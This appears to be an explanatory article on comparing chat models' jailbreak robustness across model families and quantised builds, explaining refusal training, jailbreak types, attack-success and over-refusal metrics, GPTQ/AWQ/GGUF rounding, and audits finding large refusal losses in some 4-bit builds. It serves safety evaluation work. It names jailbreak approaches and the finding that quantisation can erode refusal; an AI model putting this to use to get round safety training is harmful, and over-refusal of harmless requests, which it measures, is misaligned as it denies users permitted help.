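# Comparing jailbreak robustness across model families and quantisation formats

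## Refusal, jailbreaks, model families and quantised builds

A chat model is a language model trained to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine what a model writes, so that anyone can download and run the model. Llama, Qwen and Gemma are open-weight models of this kind. Many people who run them use a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Jailbreak robustness is the degree to which a model keeps declining harmful requests when someone words them to get round its training. Developers usually measure it on the full-precision model. A separate comparison is needed to show whether the result also holds for quantised copies, and whether it holds equally for every developer's models.

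### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text. This stage doesn't specifically teach it to treat harmful requests differently from other text, and it learns to refuse them in later training.

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with model replies and adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. Some of the prompts are harmful, and the reply that goes with them is a refusal. The training minimises

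L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ]

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the reply's token at position t, and π_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that token after the prompt and the tokens before it. Refusals and ordinary answers go through the same formula. It does not take many refusals: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 5% of the training pairs was often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

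A reinforcement learning step usually follows. The model writes replies, a scoring model grades them, and training makes the well-graded ones more likely. The grading criteria differ between developers and change over time. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved from grading whether the model had correctly refused to using the reward r = h · s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, both from 0 to 1. An unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is, while a reply that stays general and leaves out the dangerous detail can still score well. A model trained this way may partly answer a risky question, so a count of refusals will make it look laxer than a model that declines outright.

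A model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights that produce the rest of its output, not in a separate file, so changing those weights might change it.

Commercial services add safeguards beyond the model's own refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the model's written refusal from the provider's input classifier, which stops a request before or during generation, and from a filter on the finished output. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the written refusal unless they install filters themselves.

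### What a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce harmful content that it would otherwise refuse to produce. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a transformation in which the attacker turns a plain harmful request P into a new prompt P′. The paper also counts attacks that leave the request alone and alter the model's configuration, such as its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation) or the way it picks tokens. Some attacks set the request inside a story, some translate it into a language rare in the training data, and some use a program to search for wording that works.

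*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats this pair as a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific causes of particular failures as poorly understood. If the hypothesis is right, robustness depends heavily on each developer's choice of data and objectives, so the robustness of one developer's models is a poor predictor of the robustness of another's.

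### Refusal rate, attack success rate and over-refusal

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attack prompts that draw a reply judged harmful. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, and *OR-Bench* (2024) gives the usual definition, a refusal when a safe and plausible answer was possible. Measuring any of the three requires a judge to label each reply, which can be a person, a keyword rule or another model.

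Harmless test prompts have to look a little dangerous, or nearly every model will pass. *aiXamine* (2025) uses the stock example of asking how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a program. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), several chat models of 2023 refused innocent questions because of words like "kill", but the problem has since become less prominent. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public set of 100 harmful requests, pairs each one with a harmless request on the same topic. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, also uses harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, which can expose a model that refuses that style regardless of content.

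Suppose a tester gives the same 500 prompts to a full-precision model and to a 4-bit copy of it. The numbers here are invented.

| Prompts | What the tester counts | Full precision | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 200 plain harmful requests | Refusals | 180 (90%) | 186 (93%) |
| 200 attack prompts | Replies judged harmful | 50 (25%) | 40 (20%) |
| 100 harmless requests | Refusals | 4 (4%) | 13 (13%) |

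The copy refuses more harmful requests and its ASR is 5 percentage points lower (first two rows), but it has also become three times as likely to refuse harmless requests (third row). It may simply be refusing more of everything. Testing only harmful prompts would not distinguish over-refusal from improved safety.

A copy that refuses less is the more obvious worry, because it will help with things that the developer's tests indicated it would decline. Both increases and decreases in refusal matter to anyone who relies on those tests. Chouldechova and colleagues also note that researchers increasingly question equating refusal with safety.

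The same table also gives the shift and the churn. The shift is the change in a rate between the two versions, here −5 points for ASR. The churn is the share of prompts whose labels changed. For example, if 20 of the 200 attack prompts went from harmful to not harmful and 10 went the other way, the harmful count would fall from 50 to 40 and the churn would be 15% (30 of 200). Churn can be large even when the shift is zero.

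ASR and refusal rate need not add up to 100%, even on the same prompts. The first judge labelled 150 of the full-precision model's replies to attack prompts as not harmful. Perhaps 130 of these are refusals and 20 are nonsense or off-topic. A keyword rule that counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success would also count those 20, giving an ASR of 35% instead of 25%.

The number of attempts matters as well. Many attacks try several prompts for each request and count the request as a success if any reply passes. As Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out, the ASR is then a share of requests and no longer a share of replies. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

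1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time (p = 1%), at least one of 90 attempts against the same model succeeds about 60% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the mistake of comparing success rates based on different numbers of attempts to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

### Families, originals and builds

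A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a design, training data and safety training, such as Llama 3.2 or Qwen2.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical family, with five sizes from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters (a parameter is roughly one weight). The five models share safety policies and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, but their designs differ in places. One sends each token through only part of its network, and the 12-billion-parameter model processes images and sound differently from the others. Developers also build on one another's models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B uses Llama's design, but DeepSeek trained it further, so a result for Llama's own chat model may not hold for it.

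The original is the 16-bit checkpoint, the saved set of weights from which people make quantised copies. Its weights are in either fp16 or bf16, number formats that use two bytes per weight.

A format is a scheme for storing weights at lower precision, such as GPTQ INT4, AWQ INT4 or GGUF Q4_K_M, and each format rounds differently. A build is one particular quantised copy, defined by its source checkpoint, the tool, the settings and any calibration data, which is sample text that some tools use to decide which weights to preserve most carefully. Two files with Q4_K_M in their names may therefore be different builds. For example, the documentation for llama.cpp's conversion tool, *quantize*, lists options to use such sample text, to leave the output layer unquantised, and to quantise an already quantised file, with a warning that this last option can severely reduce quality.

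A developer's own quantised build can differ from the original model by more than rounding. Google DeepMind used quantisation-aware training for its quantised Gemma 4 models, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. A volunteer who converts the published 16-bit checkpoint to Q4_0, a format Google DeepMind also uses, therefore gets different weights from Google DeepMind's Q4_0 build, even though the format name is the same.

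### Why the tested model is often not the one that runs

People quantise mainly to save memory. The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 GB at 16 bits and would need 3.5 GB at exactly 4 bits. The Q4_0 format also stores scaling factors, which bring it to about 4.5 bits per weight, and an older edition of the llama.cpp documentation lists the model's size as 3.9 GB. A laptop with 8 GB of memory can hold the Q4_0 version but not the 16-bit one. People also quantise for speed. In the newer edition's measurements, Llama-3.1-8B generates about 29 tokens a second at 16 bits and 72 as a Q4_K_M build.

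The saving from quantisation varies. Google DeepMind lists the 12-billion Gemma 4 at 24.0 GB in bf16 and 7.65 GB in Q4_0. *You Had One Job* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-7B at 14.18 GB and its GPTQ and AWQ builds at 5.19 GB. About 2 GB of that 5.19 GB is the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, which are still at 16 bits, so a "4-bit" file like this is only mostly 4-bit. Raschka explains in *LLM Memory Calculator* that a running model needs working memory in addition to its weights.

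Published model sizes vary in the precision and units they use. llama.cpp's newer documentation gives the "original size" of Llama-3.1-8B as 32.1 GB, which is the size at 32 bits. The 16-bit file is 14.96 GiB, or about 16 GB (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB), and the Q4_K_M build is 4.9 GB.

The developer evaluates the original model, but the user runs a quantised copy. Kaya observes that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command. Whoever makes the copy may check only that it still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, says that quality tests usually come first and direct safety tests come later, if at all.

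### Confounding

A tester measures how quantisation affects refusal by comparing two results, which should come from models that match in every other respect. Confounding occurs when two things change at once and the tester credits the difference to one of them. Yuan and colleagues' study of safety training includes both a clean and a confounded comparison. One pair of models shares its design, data and training recipe and differs only in safety training. The other pair, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, differs in safety training, design, data and general ability, so a gap between them could come from any of these. The researchers acknowledge that this pair is the less clean test.

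With quantised models, the family, the format and the serving engine are the three things most likely to get mixed up. A serving engine is the software that runs the model, such as llama.cpp, vLLM or Hugging Face's transformers library. It may apply the chat template, which marks where the system, user and assistant turns begin and end, and it supplies default settings for choosing tokens. Chao and colleagues warn that tokenisation, sampling and system prompts can each make jailbreak results vary widely.

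Format and engine tend to change together, because GGUF files are made for llama.cpp while testers commonly run originals in transformers or vLLM. If a GGUF build in llama.cpp refuses less than the original in transformers, the difference could come from the weights or the software. For example, the engine might have applied the chat template wrongly, in which case a different build would not help. Kaya's design avoids this problem by also converting the original to a 16-bit GGUF file and running it in llama.cpp, so that the 4-bit file can be compared with it in the same engine. A two-by-two comparison of format and engine also estimates the two effects separately.

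A tester who ranks Llama against Qwen using an AWQ build of one and a GGUF build of the other can't separate the effect of model family from that of format. Even when the format is the same, the builds may come from different makers. *PRISM* (2026), for example, lists GGUF files for Qwen3-8B from Qwen's own repository and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from an independent uploader. A difference in refusal rates between those builds could come from the family or from how each maker produced the build.

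## How GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ change a model's weights

fp16, GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF are different kinds of things, though result tables often list them as four alternatives. fp16 and bf16 are number formats. GPTQ and AWQ are algorithms that choose the rounded value of each weight. GGUF is a file format designed, according to its specification, *gguf.md*, to hold everything needed to load a model in a single file. A GGUF file can store weights at 16 bits or in any of the more than twenty quantised types that *gguf format* lists.

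"GGUF against AWQ" therefore doesn't fully specify a comparison. The GGUF file might be a Q4_K_M build, at about five bits per weight, or a Q8_0 build, at more than eight. It may also include AWQ's scaling. Qwen's documentation, for example, shows how to convert a 16-bit GGUF file of Qwen2.5-7B, with that scaling already applied, to Q8_0.

GPTQ, AWQ and the common GGUF types change only the weights. The file stores small integer codes, and the serving engine turns them back into ordinary numbers when it computes with them, as Qwen's *llama.cpp* explains for GGUF. These numbers differ slightly from the original weights by a rounding error.

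### Rounding a group of weights

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. The tool splits the weights into groups and gives each group a step size Δ. It then replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of the step:

ŵ = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 7

A 4-bit code has 16 possible values, and this version uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. For a group of four weights whose largest is 0.70, the step is 0.70/7 = 0.10. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation with 1.40 in place of 0.70.

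| | | | | |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original weights | 0.12 | −0.32 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Rounded, step 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Same group with one larger weight | 0.12 | −0.32 | 0.04 | 1.40 |
| Rounded, step 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0 | 1.40 |

The step doubles, and the errors on 0.12 and −0.32 grow from 0.02 to 0.08, although neither weight has changed. The error on 0.04 stays the same. A larger step increases the error on average, but not for every weight.

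Tools therefore use small groups, so that a large weight affects only its own group. Each group needs its own step size, so smaller groups make a larger file. Real groups have more than four weights. *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025) gives 128 as AWQ's default group size.

### GPTQ

Round-to-nearest rounds each weight separately, so errors can add up. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. If two inputs tend to rise and fall together, and both their weights are rounded down, the two errors push the output in the same direction.

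GPTQ chooses rounded values whose errors partly cancel. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, described the algorithm, which handles one layer at a time and looks for the quantised weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is the layer's original weight matrix and X is the set of inputs that reach the layer when calibration text runs through the model. The algorithm goes through the weights of each row in order. After rounding weight w_q, it adjusts all the weights in the row that it has not yet rounded by

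δ = −(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq · (H⁻¹)_:,q

Here quant(w_q) is the rounded value of w_q, and H = 2XXᵀ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the squared error. Each entry of H measures how strongly two inputs vary together in the calibration text. In the inverse of H, [H⁻¹]_qq is the qth diagonal entry and (H⁻¹)_:,q is the qth column.

This example uses only the weights 0.12 and 0.04 from the group above, with the step at 0.10. In this example, their inputs each have a mean square of 1 and the mean of their product is 0.8, so the inputs mostly move together.

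1. GPTQ rounds 0.12 to 0.10, which is 0.02 too low.
2. To compensate, it raises 0.04 by 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, to 0.056.
3. It rounds 0.056 to 0.10. Plain rounding would have turned 0.04 into 0.

The weight that began at 0.04 is now further from that value than plain rounding would have left it, but the layer's output is more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.0021 instead of 0.0033. If the mean product in the calibration text had been 0.4, the correction would have been 0.008 and the weight would have rounded to 0. The choice of calibration text can therefore affect which value a weight gets.

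Frantar and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens each from C4, a collection of crawled web pages. After quantising one block of layers, GPTQ passes the text through the quantised block to get the inputs for the next one. The rounding in later blocks therefore depends on the errors in earlier ones.

Much of the paper is about making this fast enough for large models. An earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, chose the rounding order separately for each row, always picking the weight that would add the least error. GPTQ uses the same order for every row, so it updates H⁻¹ only once per column, and it works on 128 columns at a time. In models with more than a few billion parameters, repeated updates of H⁻¹ built up numerical errors that could ruin a layer. GPTQ avoids this by computing the needed parts in advance with a Cholesky decomposition, a more stable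 way to factor a matrix, and by adding a small constant to the diagonal of H.

The GPTQ paper evaluates quantised models mainly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). On OPT-175B, a large model from Meta, 4-bit round-to-nearest quantisation raised perplexity from 8.34 to 10.54, while GPTQ raised it only to 8.37.

### AWQ

AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantisation, also uses calibration text but doesn't adjust some weights to compensate for errors in others. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) first rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the channels at 16 bits (a channel is one input to a layer together with the weights that multiply it). Keeping the channels with the largest weights lowered perplexity only to 22.37, but keeping those with the largest activations,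 or input values, lowered it to 11.39.

Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights within a layer is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects the important channels by scaling them instead. It multiplies a channel's weights by a factor s > 1 before rounding and divides the channel's input by s. Without rounding, the two operations would cancel exactly. With rounding, the error in the output becomes

Δ′ · RoundErr(w·s / Δ′) · x / s

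where Δ′ is the group's step after scaling, x is the input, and RoundErr is the distance to the nearest whole number, about 0.25 on average. If the step doesn't change, the average error shrinks by a factor of s.

In the four-weight group, doubling 0.04 gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.10, and halving that gives 0.05. The error falls from 0.04 to 0.01. But if the channel to be protected contains the 0.70, doubling it to 1.40 also doubles the step, and the neighbouring weights get the larger errors shown in the table. Lin and colleagues observed this trade-off on OPT-6.7B, where perplexity was 11.92 when they scaled the top 1% of channels by 2 and 12.36 when they scaled them by 4.

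AWQ therefore searches for a compromise. It sets each channel's factor to

s = (average activation magnitude of the channel)^α

and tries values of α between 0 (no scaling) and 1, keeping the one that changes the layer's output least on the calibration text. It also clips some extreme weights to reduce the error further.

### GGUF k-quants

The k-quants are the GGUF types with a K in their names, such as Q4_K. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) wrote out the k-quant algorithm in *Mind the Gap*, and they believe theirs is the first formal description outside llama.cpp's source code.

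A k-quant divides the weights into super-blocks of 256. In Q4_K, each super-block contains 8 blocks of 32 weights. Each weight comes back as q · a + b, where q is its 4-bit code, a is the block's scale and b is the block's offset. The tool looks for the a and b that minimise

Σ vᵢ (wᵢ − (qᵢ · a + b))²

where vᵢ is the importance of weight wᵢ. It starts from a simple rounding, then repeatedly nudges the scale, rounds the weights again and refits a and b by weighted regression. By default the importance depends only on the weights themselves. In Q2_K, for example, vᵢ is the square of the weight. No calibration text is involved.

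The scales and offsets take up space, so the tool quantises them too, to 6 bits each in Q4_K. It then rounds the weights a final time using these less precise scales. The software company Modular documents the resulting layout in *block_Q4_K*: 4 bytes for two 16-bit numbers that apply to the whole super-block, 12 bytes for the scales and offsets, and 128 bytes for the codes. The total is 144 bytes for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight.

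A name like Q4_K_M refers to a mixture of types. According to a model page by the Hugging Face user datatab, Q4_K_M uses the 6-bit type Q6_K for half of the tensors (weight matrices) in two groups, one in the attention layers and one in the feed-forward layers, and Q4_K for the rest. The final S, M or L stands for small, medium or large and shows how much of the model gets the higher precision. The *--pure* setting in llama.cpp's *quantize* tool turns the mixing off.

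The quantisation recipe that a build name refers to can also change. One revision of llama.cpp switched some tensors in the first two layers of Q4_K_S builds to the 6-bit type. The LLaMA-2 file grew from 3.563 to 3.592 GB, and the model's perplexity fell from 6.00 to 5.91.

### The role of calibration data and importance matrices

K-quants can use calibration text through an importance matrix, or imatrix. llama.cpp's *imatrix* tool runs a text file through the model and adds up the squared activations for each channel. The *quantize* tool can then use these sums as importance scores to reduce rounding error where the inputs are large. Its documentation calls this option "highly recommended". The separate i-quant types, such as IQ4_XS, rely more heavily on calibration data.

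The methods differ in how much information they use from the calibration text. GPTQ uses the full matrix XXᵀ, which includes the relationship between every pair of inputs. An importance matrix contains only the diagonal of XXᵀ, which holds the sums of squares. AWQ derives its scaling factors from one average per channel, although it also uses cached inputs to choose α. Round-to-nearest and default k-quants use no calibration text.

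A quantisation method that relies more on its calibration text can overfit to it. Lin and colleagues quantised OPT-6.7B to 3 bits after calibrating on either medical abstracts or company emails, and measured perplexity on both. Calibrating on one kind of text and testing on the other raised perplexity by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ and by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ, compared with using the same kind for both. The team invented AWQ and ran this test on a 3-bit model without chat training, so the results show that GPTQ can be sensitive to its calibration text but not how much this matters for a 4-bit chat model.

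The usual calibration texts are not much like conversations with a chat model. Frantar and colleagues used web pages, Lin and colleagues used a sample of the Pile (a large mixed collection of text for pre-training), and llama.cpp's documentation gives a Wikipedia file as its example. Even when the calibration text consists of chats, the *imatrix* tool treats the chat template's markers as ordinary characters unless the *--parse-special* option is set.

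### FP8, MXFP4 and NVFP4

The values in the integer grids above are evenly spaced, while those in low-precision floating-point formats are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. FP8 uses 8 bits, and its common E4M3 version has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction. FP8 builds often store activations at 8 bits as well, unlike the weight-only methods above.

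MXFP4 and NVFP4 both store each weight as a 4-bit number that can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 weights a scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, gives each block of 16 an 8-bit floating-point scale, which can fit the block more closely, and adds one scale for the whole tensor. Both are number formats, so a tool can combine them with a rounding algorithm such as GPTQ.

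### Bits per weight

A "4-bit" build takes more than 4 bits per weight, because each group's scale and any offset need space:

bits per weight = bits per code + (bits for the group's scale and offset) / group size

A typical 4-bit GPTQ or AWQ build stores a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit offset for every 128 weights, which gives 4 + 20/128 ≈ 4.16 bits per weight. The 4-bit default of mlx-lm, a library for running models on Apple computers, stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 64 weights, which gives 4 + 32/64 = 4.50 bits per weight.

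| Build or type | Bits per weight | What the figure covers |
|---|---:|---|
| INT4, groups of 128 | 4.16 | Quantised layers |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | Quantised layers |
| Q4_K | 4.50 | Quantised layers |
| NVFP4 | 4.50 | Quantised layers |
| mlx-lm 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.50 | Quantised layers |
| Q4_K_S | 4.67 | Whole Llama-3.1-8B file |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | Whole Llama-3.1-8B file |
| mlx-lm 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.00 | Quantised layers |
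| Q8_0 | 8.50 | Whole Llama-3.1-8B file |

The whole-file figures are llama.cpp's own measurements, and they vary with the model. The figure is 5.00 for Kaya's Q4_K_M builds of models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

The number of bits per weight in a model's quantised layers can be a misleading guide to the whole file. In *You Had One Job*, the GPTQ and AWQ builds of Qwen2.5-7B are 5.19 GB each, compared with 14.18 GB for the 16-bit original. Including their 16-bit token tables, they average about 5.9 bits per weight (16 × 5.19/14.18). The AWQ build averages more bits per weight than a typical Q4_K_M build, even though it uses fewer in its quantised layers.

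### Same number of bits, different errors

Two builds can use the same number of bits and still round the same weight differently. The table shows the four example weights under three 4-bit schemes. The min-to-max grid has 16 values spaced evenly from the group's smallest weight to its largest.

| Scheme | 0.12 | −0.32 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Symmetric, step 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
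| Min-to-max, step 0.068 | 0.088 | −0.32 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| MXFP4, scale 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.75 |

The weight 0.12 comes out too low under the first two schemes and too high under MXFP4. Lin and colleagues' version of the symmetric scheme divides the largest weight by 8 instead of 7, which would turn −0.32 into −0.35. GPTQ's corrections, AWQ's scaling and the choice of calibration text also change the pattern of errors.

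These differences affect how well a model predicts text. Kaya made default, AWQ and GPTQ builds with mlx-lm, all at 4.50 bits per weight, and measured how much less likely the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts were under each build. For Llama-3.2-3B, the drop per token was 0.038 with the default rounding, 0.032 with AWQ and 0.043 with GPTQ. For Qwen2.5-3B, it was 0.144 with the default and 0.080 with AWQ. With both methods, the drop was more than twice as large for Qwen2.5-3B as for Llama-3.2-3B, so how much a format affects prediction also depends on the model.

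Lin and colleagues found that changing the order in which GPTQ processed the weights of LLaMA-7B could reverse its ranking against plain rounding. At 4 bits, GPTQ initially had a perplexity of 6.22, worse than plain rounding at 5.96. With the changed order, its perplexity fell to 5.83. AWQ scored 5.78, and the 16-bit model scored 5.68.

In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, the broadest recent comparison on general tasks, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) tested GPTQ, AWQ, FP8 and SmoothQuant (an 8-bit method that also quantises activations). They used 13 datasets and models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They concluded that FP8 was the most robust and that AWQ usually beat GPTQ. FP8's advantage is unsurprising because it uses twice as many bits as the 4-bit builds.

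The case for AWQ over GPTQ is less clear than that conclusion suggests. The table gives average scores on six of the datasets, including school mathematics and general knowledge.

| Model | 16-bit | FP8 | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.8 | 47.7 | 42.1 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2 | 69.4 | 67.4 | 68.0 or 66.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.3 | not listed | 78.5 | 78.6 |

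The two GPTQ scores for Llama-3.1-8B come from different tools, AutoGPTQ and llmcompressor. AWQ's score falls between them, so the ranking of GPTQ and AWQ depends on which tool made the GPTQ build. The table also shows that 4-bit rounding degrades the 1-billion-parameter model far more than the 70-billion one.

Averages can also hide a large loss on a single skill. The AWQ build of Llama-3.1-405B averaged slightly above the original on these six datasets, but its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 76.2 to 47.5. The comparison doesn't include k-quants, so it can't show how Q4_K_M ranks against AWQ or GPTQ.

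### None of these methods aims to preserve refusal

GPTQ and AWQ minimise the change in each layer's output on the calibration text, while default k-quants minimise the change in the weights themselves. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard methods of this kind minimise such reconstruction errors without taking safety training into account.

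These objectives protect refusal indirectly, because a build that reproduced every output exactly would refuse exactly what the original refuses. But when some error is unavoidable, the objectives don't favour putting it where it won't affect refusal. GPTQ sums squared errors over all the calibration tokens, so an error that could change the first word of a refusal counts no more than an equally large error in the middle of a web page. If the calibration text contains no harmful requests, the objective doesn't directly measure how the layers respond to them.

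The objectives also penalise errors of the same size equally, whether they make refusal more or less likely, so the choice of algorithm alone doesn't indicate which way a build's refusal rate will shift. Frantar and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they had measured only standard accuracy metrics such as perplexity, and called for a thorough study of how compression affects other properties, particularly bias.

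## What audits of quantised models have found, and why they disagree

Researchers disagree about how quantisation changes refusal. Some report that 4-bit builds refuse much less, some find little change, and some find that certain models refuse more.

The earliest audits are hard to compare with current ones. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies from 2024, three of which used only multiple-choice questions. These test whether a model recognises a safe answer, but not whether it refuses a request. Another of the six found that quantised copies of Vicuna 13B resisted complex jailbreaks better than the original did. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) instead found that 4-bit weights tended to reduce safety, by 10.5% for Llama 3, while models with 8-bit weights and activations stayed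 as safe as before.

### Large losses of refusal under AWQ and GPTQ

Kadadekar reports the largest losses, having tested six models from four families (Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen), none with more than 7.6 billion parameters. The tests cover GGUF builds of each model down to Q2_K, a 4-bit GPTQ build of each, and a 4-bit AWQ build of each except phi-2. Including the baselines, that makes 51 combinations of model and format. Kadadekar tested each combination with 735 prompts that measure quality, such as requests for summaries or code, and 468 that measure safety.

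Kadadekar calls a row "hidden-danger" if its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points while its quality score drops by no more than 2. Someone who tested safety only when quality had dropped would approve such a build. Nine rows meet the definition and a tenth comes close. The audit includes only eleven AWQ or GPTQ builds, and seven of them are among the nine. The table lists those seven, with all figures given as changes in percentage points. BERTScore measures how close a reply's meaning is to that of a reference answer.

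| Model | Refusal, AWQ | Refusal, GPTQ | BERTScore, AWQ | BERTScore, GPTQ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −61.8 | −68.2 | +8.3 | +8.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −22.7 | −20.9 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | −15.9 | −12.3 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| phi-2 | no build | −55.5 | no build | +3.2 |

The four Qwen builds in AWQ and GPTQ had refusal rates 14 to 48 points lower after quantisation. They don't meet the definition because their quality also fell.

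GGUF builds changed much less than AWQ and GPTQ builds. When Gemma 3 12B, the audit's main judge, labelled the replies, no Q5_K_M or Q4_K_M build changed by more than 2.73 points in either direction. The largest changes were 8.18 points for Q3_K_S, 16.36 for Q2_K, 51.36 for GPTQ and 56.82 for AWQ. Kadadekar still doesn't treat any format as safe by default. The audit's approval procedure rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds, and even Q5_K_M builds need a review of the specific model.

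### The baseline, engine and labels behind those losses

Whether these losses can be attributed to rounding depends on what Kadadekar compared the AWQ and GPTQ builds with. The paper omits some details, but reports from Banterhearts, the research project behind it, supply several. According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which has not been formally peer reviewed, the baseline is the 16-bit model for the four smaller models and the Q8_0 build for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The figures for those two models therefore compare a 4-bit build with an 8-bit one, not with the original.

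The formats also ran on different engines. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) lists Ollama, which runs models through llama.cpp, for GGUF builds and Transformers for AWQ and GPTQ builds. Its 40 GGUF rows include the 16-bit baselines, which therefore seem to have run in Ollama too. If so, every AWQ and GPTQ figure reflects a change of engine as well as format. Kadadekar's paper doesn't state which chat template either engine applied.

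A tester could check for an engine effect by running the 16-bit originals in Transformers on the same safety prompts. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026) describes runs of the originals outside Ollama to study their internal activity, but these were single forward passes and produced no full replies to label.

The quality scores are another reason for that check. On Llama-3.2-1B, the GPTQ build gained 8.5 points of BERTScore and 27.3 points of ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Rounding rarely improves a model that much. Lee and colleagues found that 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds of a model with the same name and size lost about 6 and 10 points on general benchmarks. Banterhearts attributes the gain to the build writing long answers to harmful prompts instead of short refusals. But the quality prompts are ordinary tasks such as summarisation and classification,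 so any build should refuse few of them. A different chat template could change both the quality scores and the refusal rate, but no published run shows whether it did.

The 468 safety prompts consist of 100 plain harmful requests from the public AdvBench set, 120 jailbreak prompts, 50 questions about common misconceptions and 198 about social bias. Kadadekar's main measure seems to pool the plain requests with the jailbreak prompts, although its label, "direct refusal", suggests that it covers only the plain requests. The published losses are all multiples of 1/220, whereas losses measured on 100 prompts would be whole numbers of points. For example, the 22.73 points that Llama-3.2-3B lost under AWQ correspond to 50 replies out of 220.

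The refusal losses in the table above come from a keyword rule with about 15 patterns, and the judge's figures are often smaller. For Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, refusal fell by 68 points according to the keyword rule and 44 according to the judge. For the same model's Q2_K build, the keyword rule shows a 57-point loss, while the judge's largest change for any Q2_K build is 16 points.

Mistral-7B is the most extreme case. The rule counts 22% of its Q4_K_M build's replies as refusals, while the judge counts 93%. Its two hidden-danger rows therefore rest on changes of 12 and 16 points in a measure that misses most refusals. Both changes are smaller than 18.3 points, the smallest change that Banterhearts reports its design can reliably detect. The other five hidden-danger losses under AWQ and GPTQ are larger than that.

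Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* gives a kappa of 0.147 for agreement between automated classifiers and model judges, and 0.013 on AdvBench. A kappa of 0 means two labellers agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. Two model judges agreed much more closely when Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.873. The relabelling did not change the category of any of the ten hidden-danger or near-hidden-danger rows.

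The gap between GGUF and the other two formats remains when the labeller changes. On the judge's labels alone, the figure is still about 3 points for Q4_K_M, against more than 50 for AWQ and GPTQ at their worst. Using a second judge doesn't control for the difference in inference engine, because both judges read the same replies.

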